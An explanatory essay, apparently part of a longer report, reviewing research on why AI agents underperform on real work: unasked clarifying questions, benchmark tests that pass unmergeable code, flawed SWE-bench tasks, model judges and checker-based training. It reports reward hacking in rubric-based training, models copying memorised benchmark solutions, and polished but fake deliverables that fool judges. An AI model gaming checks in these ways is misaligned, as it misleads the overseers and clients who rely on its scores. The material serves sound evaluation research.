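Asking the client questions closed 62% of the gap between having no client and having complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The rest of the gap remained mainly because the models stopped asking too soon. Across the nine models, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when the questions ended. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the models later described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases and incompletely in 2% to 15%.

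The rows for individual requirements show that GPT-5.6 Luna met 83% of them when it could ask questions. It passed only 49% of the tasks, because each task has about five requirements and missing one fails the whole task. A real client would probably ask for a single fault to be corrected, so the pass rate understates how useful the work was. But without a client to ask, the model met fewer than two in five requirements, and one round of corrections would hardly fix that many failures.

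Real clients would presumably give worse answers than the simulated client did, so asking would recover less than it did in this experiment. The simulated client had a complete list of requirements, and a second model checked its replies before the agent saw them. Of 4,418 replies, the checker sent back 561, about 300 of which had been wrong. The owner of the evening-class company has neither a list nor a checker, and may not know that the office manager makes exceptions for illness.

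GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but it also helped build the tasks and tests, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. Its involvement matters little for the comparison between the three conditions, which used other models.

### One request spread over several messages

A client may also volunteer the details a few at a time. In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One example is a school arithmetic problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages and may mention the melting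 last. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours. The correct answer is five, since Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, using 600 instructions that covered programming, database queries, function calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. Performance fell by 39% on average when the instructions came in pieces over the conversation. Rewording did not explain the drop, because the models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces at once as a list.

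Most of the decline came from lower reliability. A model's better runs (the 90th percentile of its scores on an instruction) got only 16% worse, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. The models tended to propose a full solution early, filling the gaps with assumptions that they still relied on after the user had supplied the facts. Reminders helped somewhat. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% with the full instruction, 59.1% when it came in pieces, and 76.6% when a final message restated all the pieces.

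Those models are now old. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with some newer ones and kept GPT-4o for reference. Splitting the instruction lowered scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The loss shrank by less than a third from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which may have held back models that normally reason at length, and they didn't test the strongest models available.

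They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it, by replacing each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027. Scores for function calls rose by 0.223, but scores for code fell by 0.133, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful drafts. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. A programmer rereading old notes has a similar difficulty, since some are still useful and others were written before the client explained a requirement.

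Training can remove much of the loss, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, reasoned that a model already has the ability it needs if it can solve a problem when given all the information at once. They first taught five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to hold back or ask until they had enough information. They then trained each model to give the same final answer in the split conversation as it would give to the complete question. This removed 75% to 100% of the loss on school arithmetic and, with a little further training, most of the loss on database queries and function calls. In these conversations, however, the user always ends up supplying everything the model needs, so a model can safely learn to wait, whereas the evening-class owner may never mention the illness exception.

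### When the client changes the request

None of these experiments includes a client who changes their mind. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, each new piece adds to the earlier ones without withdrawing any of them. Some of the real clients behind SWE-Clar did change their requirements, but Li and colleagues used the final confirmed requirements when they analysed the conversations, and the simulated client worked from a fixed list.

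The nearest evidence comes from a variation on SWE-Clar in which the agent could keep questioning the client while it wrote the code. The pass rate fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash, even though the agent could still ask all its questions at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused abandoned assumptions with current requirements. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that models in split conversations rely too heavily on their first attempts.

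This result is compatible with Trinh and colleagues' finding that agents can't spot most gaps until they start work, because SWE-Clar's agents could inspect the files before asking anything. Together, the findings favour inspecting the files first, then asking questions, then building. A human programmer might well choose the same order, but real jobs don't always allow it. In the conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients revealed about 69% of the later requirements in the first quarter of the period between the first and last messages. The rest arrived afterwards, possibly after the programmer had started building.

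If new information during the work causes this much trouble when it only fills gaps, a reversed requirement is likely to cause at least as much. When the evening-class owner switches from cash to credit, the programmer must discard some finished work and keep the rest. We can't tell from this evidence how well current models do that.

### METR's messiness scores

Another approach compares untidy tasks with tidy ones without changing either. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR measured a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. When the paper appeared, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The researchers made their forecasts for real software work conditional on this result carrying over to it.

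METR scored many of its tasks for messiness. A task earned a point for each feature that makes real work harder than a typical test, such as an unfamiliar situation, a limited resource that a mistake could use up, or a need to coordinate with others in real time. Models succeeded less often on messier tasks than their length alone would predict, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

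The lower success rate on messy tasks suggests that benchmark scores overstate models' ability, but the similar rate of improvement suggests that models will reach a given level on messy tasks some time after they reach it on clean ones. If models weren't improving on messy tasks, the outlook for paid work would be quite different.

However, even the messiest tasks in METR's comparison were tidy by the standards of much paid work. As Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a program could score all of METR's tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The similar trends may therefore not extend to a job like the refund program, where nobody can write the tests until the owner has chosen between 48 hours and seven days.

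### Knowledge that nobody has put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face without being able to say how. The economist David Autor applied this idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Programmers had to spell out every step for a computer, so they could automate work whose rules people could state, such as routine calculation, but made much less progress with work that people do by judgement and common sense. Autor called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox.

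He described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the machine no longer needs judgement, as they do on an assembly line. Benchmark designers do something similar when they clean up a task. Engineers can also have the machine learn from examples, so that nobody has to state the rules. Language models learn this way, and it has worked well enough that the paradox is now a much weaker barrier. No programmer could write down the rules for tactfully refusing a customer a late refund, but models have seen enough such refusals to write one.

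Learning from examples works only where examples exist, and much of what people know at work is specific to one organisation. Some of this knowledge is easy to explain, but some isn't. A newcomer could ask the office manager about the illness exception, and she could explain it in one sentence. She may also have a sense of which customers are inventing an illness, but be unable to explain it. To acquire that sense, the newcomer would need to see many of her decisions and how they turned out.

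The experiments described so far deal almost entirely with information that someone could put into words. The simulated clients and users answer from written text, and every gap that Trinh and colleagues planted had to have a single unambiguous answer. SWE-Clar also left out design-oriented jobs that are hard to judge objectively. The success of asking questions in these studies therefore doesn't show how models would cope with knowledge like the office manager's.

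### Is missing context a problem of deployment?

One could reply that these experiments handicap the model in a way no sensible employer would. A new employee would also do badly with no access to the company's files, no memory of past jobs and nobody to ask. An employer can give a model the shared drive, a record of earlier decisions and permission to message the owner. On this view, much of the context is missing because of how companies set the system up, and they will get better at it.

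SWE-Clar's results give this reply considerable support, because the models could complete most of the tasks once they had the full requirements. Without a client, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 94 of the 100 tasks. With complete requirements it failed 25, so information alone removed nearly three-quarters of the failures. GLM-5.3 Flash's failures fell by about 70%, from 95 to 29.

Access to files is less certain to provide the information. The agents in SWE-Clar always had the project folder, and with the folder alone they passed about one task in twenty. A company's real archive would hold more, including old emails in which the office manager grants refunds to people who were ill. An agent that searched those emails might work out the exception for itself. But the archive would also contain abandoned spreadsheets and outdated terms of sale, and the agent would have to tell which documents still apply.

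Giving agents permission to ask questions does little by itself. Trinh and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking, and the agents neglected it. An explicit instruction to ask before starting works much better, and an employer can add one in a sentence. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered most of the performance it had lost on vague software issues. GPT-5.6 Luna still fell well short of what it could do with complete requirements, because it couldn't determine when it had asked enough questions. Access to more people wouldn't remove that limit on the model's ability.

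This limit may not last. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, by rewarding questions about information deliberately left out of a task and penalising irrelevant ones. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something more general than what to ask in one domain. Like the results on split conversations and on the small question-asking model, this was a clear gain from a modest amount of training. In all three cases, the researchers could reward the right question because they knew what was missing from each task, whereas an employer's ordinary requests don't come with a list of what they leave out.

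These studies test memory less than any other part of the reply, because in all of them the agent is new to the client or project. Someone who wrote the company's booking system last year already knows which spreadsheet is current and whom to ask about refunds, and an agent with good records of that job might know too. The experiments with "Acknowledged" suggest some caution, since a model's record of its own work can mislead it as well as help it.

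The reply also leaves open who supplies the context. Complete requirements produced the best results in SWE-Clar, but somebody had to extract them from long conversations between clients and freelancers. If the evening-class owner has to write an equally complete specification before the model can start, the owner has taken over much of the programmer's job. Answering a few good questions would take far less of the owner's time, so the model's value in a job like this depends heavily on how well it asks questions.

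## Answer keys and what they leave unscored

Once the evening-class programmer has learned the rules and written the refund program, somebody still has to decide whether it is good enough to pay for. On a benchmark, an answer key settles this. A key is easy to apply and holds all work to the same standard, but it checks only part of what a client or colleague would care about. Developers also use keys to train models, so anything a key leaves out may be missing from the training as well as the score.

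### Numbers, tests and rubrics

The simplest key is a stored answer to a maths problem. In *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the prompt tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a marked box. A program gives 1 point if the answer in the last box is equivalent to the stored one and 0 otherwise. It ignores everything outside that box, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out still earns the point. A correct solution earns nothing if the model leaves out the box, though this is rare. On a set of 500 maths problems, Yin and colleagues found correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer in 1.8% of a small model's attempts before training and at most 0.8% afterwards. Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer is harder to deal with. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, describes work by Yuan and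 colleagues, who added criteria that penalise spurious steps.

For software tasks, the answer key is usually a set of tests that the model never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that SWE-bench uses two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and passes once the fault is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, which shows that the fix hasn't broken anything those tests cover. A solution counts only if it passes every test in both groups.

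METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a task from stdlib-js, a library of JavaScript functions, in which an AI agent had to write a function that extracts a section of text, counting characters as a reader sees them. A family emoji, which a computer stores as several joined symbols, has to count as one. The maintainer's 26 tests cover ten categories of input. In one, the text is a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, and the section from position 1 to position 2 must be the pizza, because the count starts at 0. The agent's version was about twice as long as the maintainer's and included input checks that the maintainer had left out. The tests only compare outputs, so they don't show whether the project's maintainers want those checks or whether the next programmer will find the code easy to follow.

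A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights. In one of the methods that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried, a language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

(total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria).

An essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. Suppose the evening-class company used these weights to score letters refusing late refund requests. The criteria are stating the deadline correctly (essential), explaining how to appeal (important), naming the class (optional) and not promising money (pitfall). A letter that does everything except explain the appeal scores 2.2 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.76. A letter that meets all four criteria scores 1, even if it is rude, or if the customer was ill and the office manager would have paid the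 refund.

| Key | What it checks | What can be wrong with work that gets full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Whether the final answer matches | Invalid reasoning, or an explanation nobody can follow |
| Hidden tests | Outputs for the inputs that the test writer chose | Unreadable code, missing documentation, poor fit with the rest of the project, faults on other inputs |
| Rubric | Whether the work meets each listed criterion | Anything the rubric's writer didn't list, such as rudeness or padding |

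None of these keys shows whether the client asked for the right thing. Contests lose little by leaving all this out. Nobody will have to maintain a program written for the ICPC, so it hardly matters whether anyone else can read it, but most paid software has to keep working after its author changes jobs.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR has twice measured how much this matters for software. Its August 2025 study used 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers from 20 minutes to four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the maintainers' tests. It submitted its work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer either accepts ("merges") or rejects. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time on average, plus or minus 19 points. METR's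 staff then read 15 of the pull requests and found none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems. One had passed without correctly doing what the task required. METR guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make these four ready, about a third of the time the tasks had taken the maintainers.

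Four pull requests are too few to support a percentage, and METR notes that many software projects have lower standards than these two. The study is still useful for comparison. On METR's own software tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time when a task took people an hour. Its 38% pass rate on the study's real tasks, which averaged 1.3 hours, is similar. The real tasks weren't noticeably harder for the model when a program scored them, and most of the shortfall appeared only when somebody read the code.

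METR's March 2026 study was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which changes were AI-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their decisions varied. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passed the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers would merge its work on 34%, its adjusted merge rate would be 50%, which is 10 points below its pass rate instead of 26.

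After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24.2 points below the automatic scores on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Some of the rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the fault. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any change a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half the automatic ones.

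The models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would inflate the 68% and make the AI's adjusted scores too low. The 24 points are best read as the gap between how often first drafts by agents of that period passed the tests and how often a maintainer would accept them.

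Those drafts were improving. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many changes that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

### Tests that reject correct code

An answer key can also fail work that deserves to pass. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, even though OpenAI had screened the benchmark for such flaws in 2024.

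In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation` because the original programmer wrote one, so a working solution fails if its function has a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. In one case, the description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

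These percentages imply that about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty. If nobody could pass the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so in that case flawed tasks might have caused most of the remaining failures.

However, some models did know details that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the software version that had introduced it. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, so they had evidently seen this material in training. The flawed tests lowered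 scores and the memorised fixes raised them, by unknown amounts. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but the tasks are public, so anyone can check the examples.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, and a separate team of software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

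Some of these faults raise the model's score. The engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, while the agents found 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, good guesses or prior knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

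The audits also suggest that METR's 24-point gap may be somewhat too large. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. When it had maintainers review 31 such changes on 27 tasks, they found a valid one on only one task. OpenAI's figures suggest that the tests may fail valid changes more often than that. The figures don't affect METR's other finding, that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests, because it doesn't involve changes that failed.

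### A model in place of the key

When a task has no answer key, researchers can ask people to judge the work, which is slow, or ask another model. The Center for AI Safety, which co-developed the Remote Labor Index, built a judge from a frontier AI agent for *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The judge opens the AI's work and the professional's work in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until its results for four earlier models matched the combined figure of 3.3% from human judges, then applied it to two newer models.

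| Model | Projects accepted by human judges | Projects accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked models well, and its order had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress. That seems right for ranking models but not for measuring how fast they improve. Success rose about sixfold from the earlier models to the newer ones in the automated figures, but roughly doubled in the human figures.

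One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why the error grew. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it to notice this, and current agents are weak at that kind of computer use. As models get better at making work look finished, a judge that relies on appearances will probably overrate their work more.

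Patwardhan and colleagues had GDPval's automated grader choose between an AI's work and a human professional's, and compared its choices with those of experts. A choice scores 1 for the AI, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Agreement averaged 66% between the automated grader and experts, and 71% between experts. Two graders who tossed coins and never declared a tie would average 50%, so the five-point gap, though it looks small, is about a quarter of the experts' lead over chance.

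The grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts less often when judging OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, some because the grader had no internet access and others because it could run only Python.

Human judgement is a noisy standard too. GDPval's experts often weighed style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and they disagreed fairly often. Averaging several experts can reduce that noise, but it won't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time, such as overlooking a fake picture.

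### Training with an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards puts the answer key to work during training. *ReSyn*, a 2026 paper on generating training tasks, sets out the procedure:

1. A program draws a question from a collection in which each question comes with a checker, such as a stored answer or a test suite.
2. The model writes several answers.
3. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
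4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the rewarded ones become more likely and the others less likely.

The program then repeats this with new questions. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, another 2026 paper, credits the method to Lambert and colleagues (2024) and explains that the last step usually compares each answer with the others in the same batch. Suppose two of eight answers to a question are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so in the simplest version the two correct answers score 0.75 above average and the six wrong ones 0.25 below, and the program adjusts the model in proportion. If all eight are wrong, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens most in areas that are new to the model.

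The training procedure doesn't reward qualities that the checker ignores. Code that passes the tests earns a reward of 1 whether or not it has any documentation, so this kind of training does little to correct the faults for which METR's maintainers rejected work.

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the point into a general prediction in 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Other tasks are the reverse, since fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. An answer key makes checking cheaper by doing some of the work beforehand. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

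- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- a checker can handle many solutions at once;
- its verdicts follow the real quality of the work closely;
- it can rank solutions as better or worse, and not merely as right or wrong.

A programming contest easily meets the first three conditions, and a heuristic contest like AtCoder's also meets the fifth. A logo commission does badly on nearly all of them. Ordinary software work meets the first three but falls short on the fourth: METR found that passing the tests predicted a maintainer's approval only about half the time. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much more capable at work that is easy to check.

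His main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to check. But he acknowledges that a benchmark that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. If researchers mostly build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to check, AI's record on benchmarks is weak evidence of how fast it improves at other tasks.

METR's March 2026 study is a small but more direct test. It found that merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which fits the law, but METR calls the evidence weak. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had led the field when they came out, and in scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the test score. A gap could also appear without models falling behind on quality. If maintainers always accepted half of the changes that pass, merge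 rates would rise half as fast in points as test scores. In an earlier comparison, METR found similar rates of improvement on messier and cleaner tasks. So there is good evidence that models do worse on what tests leave out, but not yet good evidence that they improve at it more slowly.

### Does the training carry over?

The law would matter less for paid work if training on checkable tasks also improved everything else. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models trained to reason and found that most of those that were good at maths had not carried their gains over to other areas.

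The method of training made a large difference. To isolate its effect, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and others learned by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. The reinforcement learning copy improved from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming benchmark, while the imitating copies got worse. On four benchmarks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage, its average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%, while the imitating copies fell to 29.0% and 21.1%. Much of the reinforcement learning copy's rise on those four came from a single benchmark, its score for following instructions hardly moved (from 69.2% to 70.0%), and all the benchmarks, like the maths problems, have answer keys.

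Yin and colleagues then tested tasks that have no answer key. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy got maths problems and a checker. Another got ordinary chatbot requests, and its rewards came from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and scores answers without access to a correct one. The last two rows of the table show how often another model rated the copy's answers above a reference model's.

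| Benchmark | Before training | Maths with a checker | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Training with a checker improved the answers to open-ended requests, but they remained well below those produced by training with the reward model. More checkable material didn't help. A model from another group, trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored about the same on open-ended requests as the copy trained on 5,000 maths problems. This supports Wei's idea of a jagged edge.

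The chat column does not fit the law well, however. That copy was never shown a correct answer, but it learned almost as much maths and programming as the copy with a checker. The copy with a checker scored higher on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%) and on a second programming benchmark (61.1% against 56.4%). Small models, at least, can evidently learn a good deal from rewards that are hard to verify.

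Models also judged the open-ended benchmarks, so the chat copy may partly have learned to write answers that score well with model judges rather than answers that people like. Yin and colleagues found that its lead on Arena-Hard persisted after a correction for length and formatting, so those two factors alone don't explain it. Answering chatbot requests is also quite different from producing a floor plan or a tax return that somebody would pay for.

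### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics can extend this training to tasks that have no single right answer. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, point out that a stored answer is a rubric with one criterion. They had language models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer the questions, using another model to reward its attempts according to the rubrics.

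On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's mark out of ten. In another experiment, rubrics written with a good reference answer available led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without one. This sort of work usually lacks a reference answer, so somebody may have to do the job well once before a model can learn it from a rubric. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, also reports consistent gains for rubrics over overall marks, but describes rewards as much harder to design where no correct answer exists.

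A later paper from a second group at Scale AI, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), shows how such training can go wrong. The group trained a model of the same size on medical and science questions. A relatively weak model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers against the rubric in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, graded them in others. At intervals, a panel of three leading models reviewed the criteria on which the answers had newly earned credit.

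With the weak checker, the share of new credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Often a criterion required two things and the checker gave credit when the answer met only one. With the stronger checker, the share was between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to give rewards and to grade the results, so part of their improvement may be credit that a stricter grader would reject.

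A better checker can't make up for what the rubric omits. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker during training, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics caused this, because they mostly rewarded answers for including particular points, which a model can do by writing more.

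METR suggested in August 2025 that the difference between tests and human review might not last if models could learn to judge qualitative work well enough to provide useful rewards. The Remote Labor Index shows that they are still far from doing so. If a developer trained a model using a judge that never opened the 3D file, the judge would reward fake bathrooms in the model's work.

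## The cost of checking work that has no answer key

The owner of the evening-class company has no answer key for the refund program. Somebody has to read the code, run it on some old cancellations and decide whether the refunds are right, and the owner has to pay for that time. A fast AI system that is right fairly often may therefore save much less time than you would expect from its speed.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much less time it takes to check GDPval's office tasks than to do them. Experts estimated that the 220 public tasks take a professional 404 minutes on average, and other people in the same occupations checked those estimates. The researchers also timed the experts who graded the work and found that they needed an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. The researchers used this figure as the time a professional would need to check a model's draft.

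### A draft, a check and a repair

In their simplest realistic scenario, a professional asks the model for a draft and checks it. If the draft is good enough, the professional uses it, and if not, does the whole job by hand. Call the human's working time *H*, the model's time *M*, the review time *R* and the model's success rate *w*. The average time per task is then

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

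The professional always spends time getting the model's draft (*M*) and reviewing it (*R*), and must also do the whole job unaided (*H*) whenever the draft fails. For GPT-5, *M* is about 4.5 minutes, *R* is 109 minutes, *H* is 404 minutes, and the share of drafts that succeed (*w*) is 39%. The average is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 44 minutes less than doing the job unaided.

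The professional could also reject a bad draft and ask for another, up to *n* times, before giving up. The average time is then

(*M* + *R*) × (1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ) ÷ *w* + (1 − *w*)ⁿ × *H*.

The first part is the time spent producing and checking drafts, and the second is the time spent doing the job by hand if all *n* drafts fail. As *n* grows, the second part approaches zero and the total approaches (*M* + *R*) ÷ *w*, which is about 291 minutes for GPT-5.

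The table shows how many times faster professionals work with AI than without it. A figure below 1 means the model slows them down.

| Model | Success rate | Nobody checks | One checked attempt | Repeated checked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The savings in money are slightly larger. GPT-5 makes the work 1.18 times cheaper with one checked attempt and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts, compared with 474 times cheaper if nobody checks.

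### The break-even success rate

We can also calculate from the averages how good a model has to be before it saves any time, though Patwardhan and colleagues do not report this result.

For GPT-5, *M* + *R* is about 113.5 minutes, or 0.28 of *H*. One attempt saves time only if the expected saving, *w* × *H*, is larger than *M* + *R*, so the success rate *w* has to exceed about 0.28. The threshold is the same for repeated attempts, because each new draft takes another *M* + *R* and has the same chance of making the manual job unnecessary. Below the threshold, every retry adds to the expected total time, which is why GPT-4o's figure falls from 0.87 to 0.46. With a success rate of 29.1%, o4-mini barely breaks even.

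Checking also limits how much time a model can save. If every draft were perfect but the professional still checked each one, a task would take 113.5 minutes, so the work would go about 3.6 times faster. If the model were also instantaneous, the work would go only 3.7 times faster.

Success rates have risen a lot since that table. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons. The company's announcement of its newer flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no GDPval score. If the success rate is 84.9% and the times are unchanged, one checked attempt makes the work about 2.3 times faster, and repeated attempts make it about 3.0 times faster. The comparison with the table is inexact because Patwardhan and colleagues define *w* as the rate at which experts prefer the model's work, while the newer figure includes ties. But a draft as good as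 a professional's is presumably usable, so counting ties as successes seems reasonable.

At that success rate, checking takes up 109 of the remaining 175 minutes. Halving the review time would make the work 3.4 times faster, saving nearly as much time as a perfect model would. A developer who wants to save office workers time may now gain as much by making drafts easier to check as by making them correct more often.

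### Which way the assumptions push

The formula makes no allowance for reviewers' mistakes, although GDPval's own experts often disagreed, and this makes AI look better than it is. It leaves out the cost of accepting a bad draft, which somebody has to repair later or live with, and the cost of rejecting a good one, which the professional then redoes unnecessarily.

The figures for repeated attempts are also optimistic because they treat every task as equally hard for the model. If a model always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, its average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that the professional will need two drafts per task on average. But the professional would accept the first draft for half of the tasks and never get an acceptable draft for the rest, however many they checked.

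Other assumptions make AI look worse. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional who sees what went wrong can adjust the prompt, so the second draft is more likely to succeed than the first, and that checking gets faster with practice. They also leave out the time someone would spend reviewing the human's work. If a supervisor spent the same 109 minutes reviewing every job done by hand, GPT-5's figure for one attempt would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

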